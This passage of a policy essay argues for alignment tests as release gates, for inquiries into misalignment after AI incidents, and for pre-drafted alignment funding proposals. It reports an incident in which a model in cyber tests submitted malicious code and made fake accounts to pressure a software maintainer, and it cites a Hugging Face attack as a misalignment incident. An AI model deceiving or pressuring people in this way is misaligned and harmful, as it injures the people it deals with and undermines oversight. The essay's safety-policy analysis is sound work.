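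Requiring a model to pass alignment tests before release would give managers a stronger reason to keep alignment staff than a budget promise would. If this requirement and the one for misuse were equally binding, moving everyone to work on the misuse filter would not get the model released any sooner, because it would still have to pass the alignment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests that are a precedent for this requirement.

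It is hard to make a misalignment gate firm. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework called for "dependable evidence" that a highly dangerous model would not start catastrophic tasks on its own initiative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the original didn't specify how to determine this or how much assurance was enough. A gate with precise tests would be easier to enforce, but it would draw researchers towards the faults those tests measure. A company could reduce this problem by having outside investigators design new tests for each model and by reserving some alignment staff for work unrelated to any gate.

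The gate also has to stay in place under the pressure of a misuse disaster. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* said a bigger test was whether OpenAI would make its emergency safeguards permanent requirements. A company can relax its own policy when customers are waiting for a model. A law requiring the same evidence from every developer would be harder to relax, and would stop a company from losing business to a less careful rival.

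Official inquiries could help by examining misalignment even when an attack looks like pure misuse. METR and Redwood Research's 2026 inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is one precedent. Another is the response of Britain's AI Security Institute to an incident in its cyber tests in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The institute published a report on the incident and improved its security, then separately investigated how alignment failures had contributed.

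After an AI-assisted bioweapon attack, investigators could similarly ask whether the model had gone beyond the attacker's request, misled anyone, or recognised the danger and helped anyway. The inquiry would cost little compared with the rest of the response. It might find that the model had simply obeyed, which would not help alignment research get funding. But without an inquiry, companies and governments could spend years trying to fix the wrong problem.

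Alignment researchers can also draft proposals now, as critics of gain-of-function research did before the 2014 laboratory accidents. Others are already preparing proposals for cyber defence. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* drew on the Hugging Face attack, a misalignment incident, to propose measures to help cyber defenders. It listed stronger alignment among the lessons but focused on cyber defence. If a misalignment incident can lead to a detailed plan for cyber defence, a misuse disaster is very unlikely to lead to a plan for alignment unless someone has written one beforehand.

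A useful draft would be easy to attach to an emergency programme. It might reserve a fixed share of any new safety money for alignment, require companies to report staff transfers, and favour filters that use a model's internal activity, since research on these filters also helps to detect deception. Legislators would be more likely to accept such terms while the money was new than after companies and laboratories depended on it. The terms would not guarantee good research, and a badly chosen quota could fund work that was alignment research only in name. Independent reviewers would have to judge the projects, as they do for ordinary research grants.
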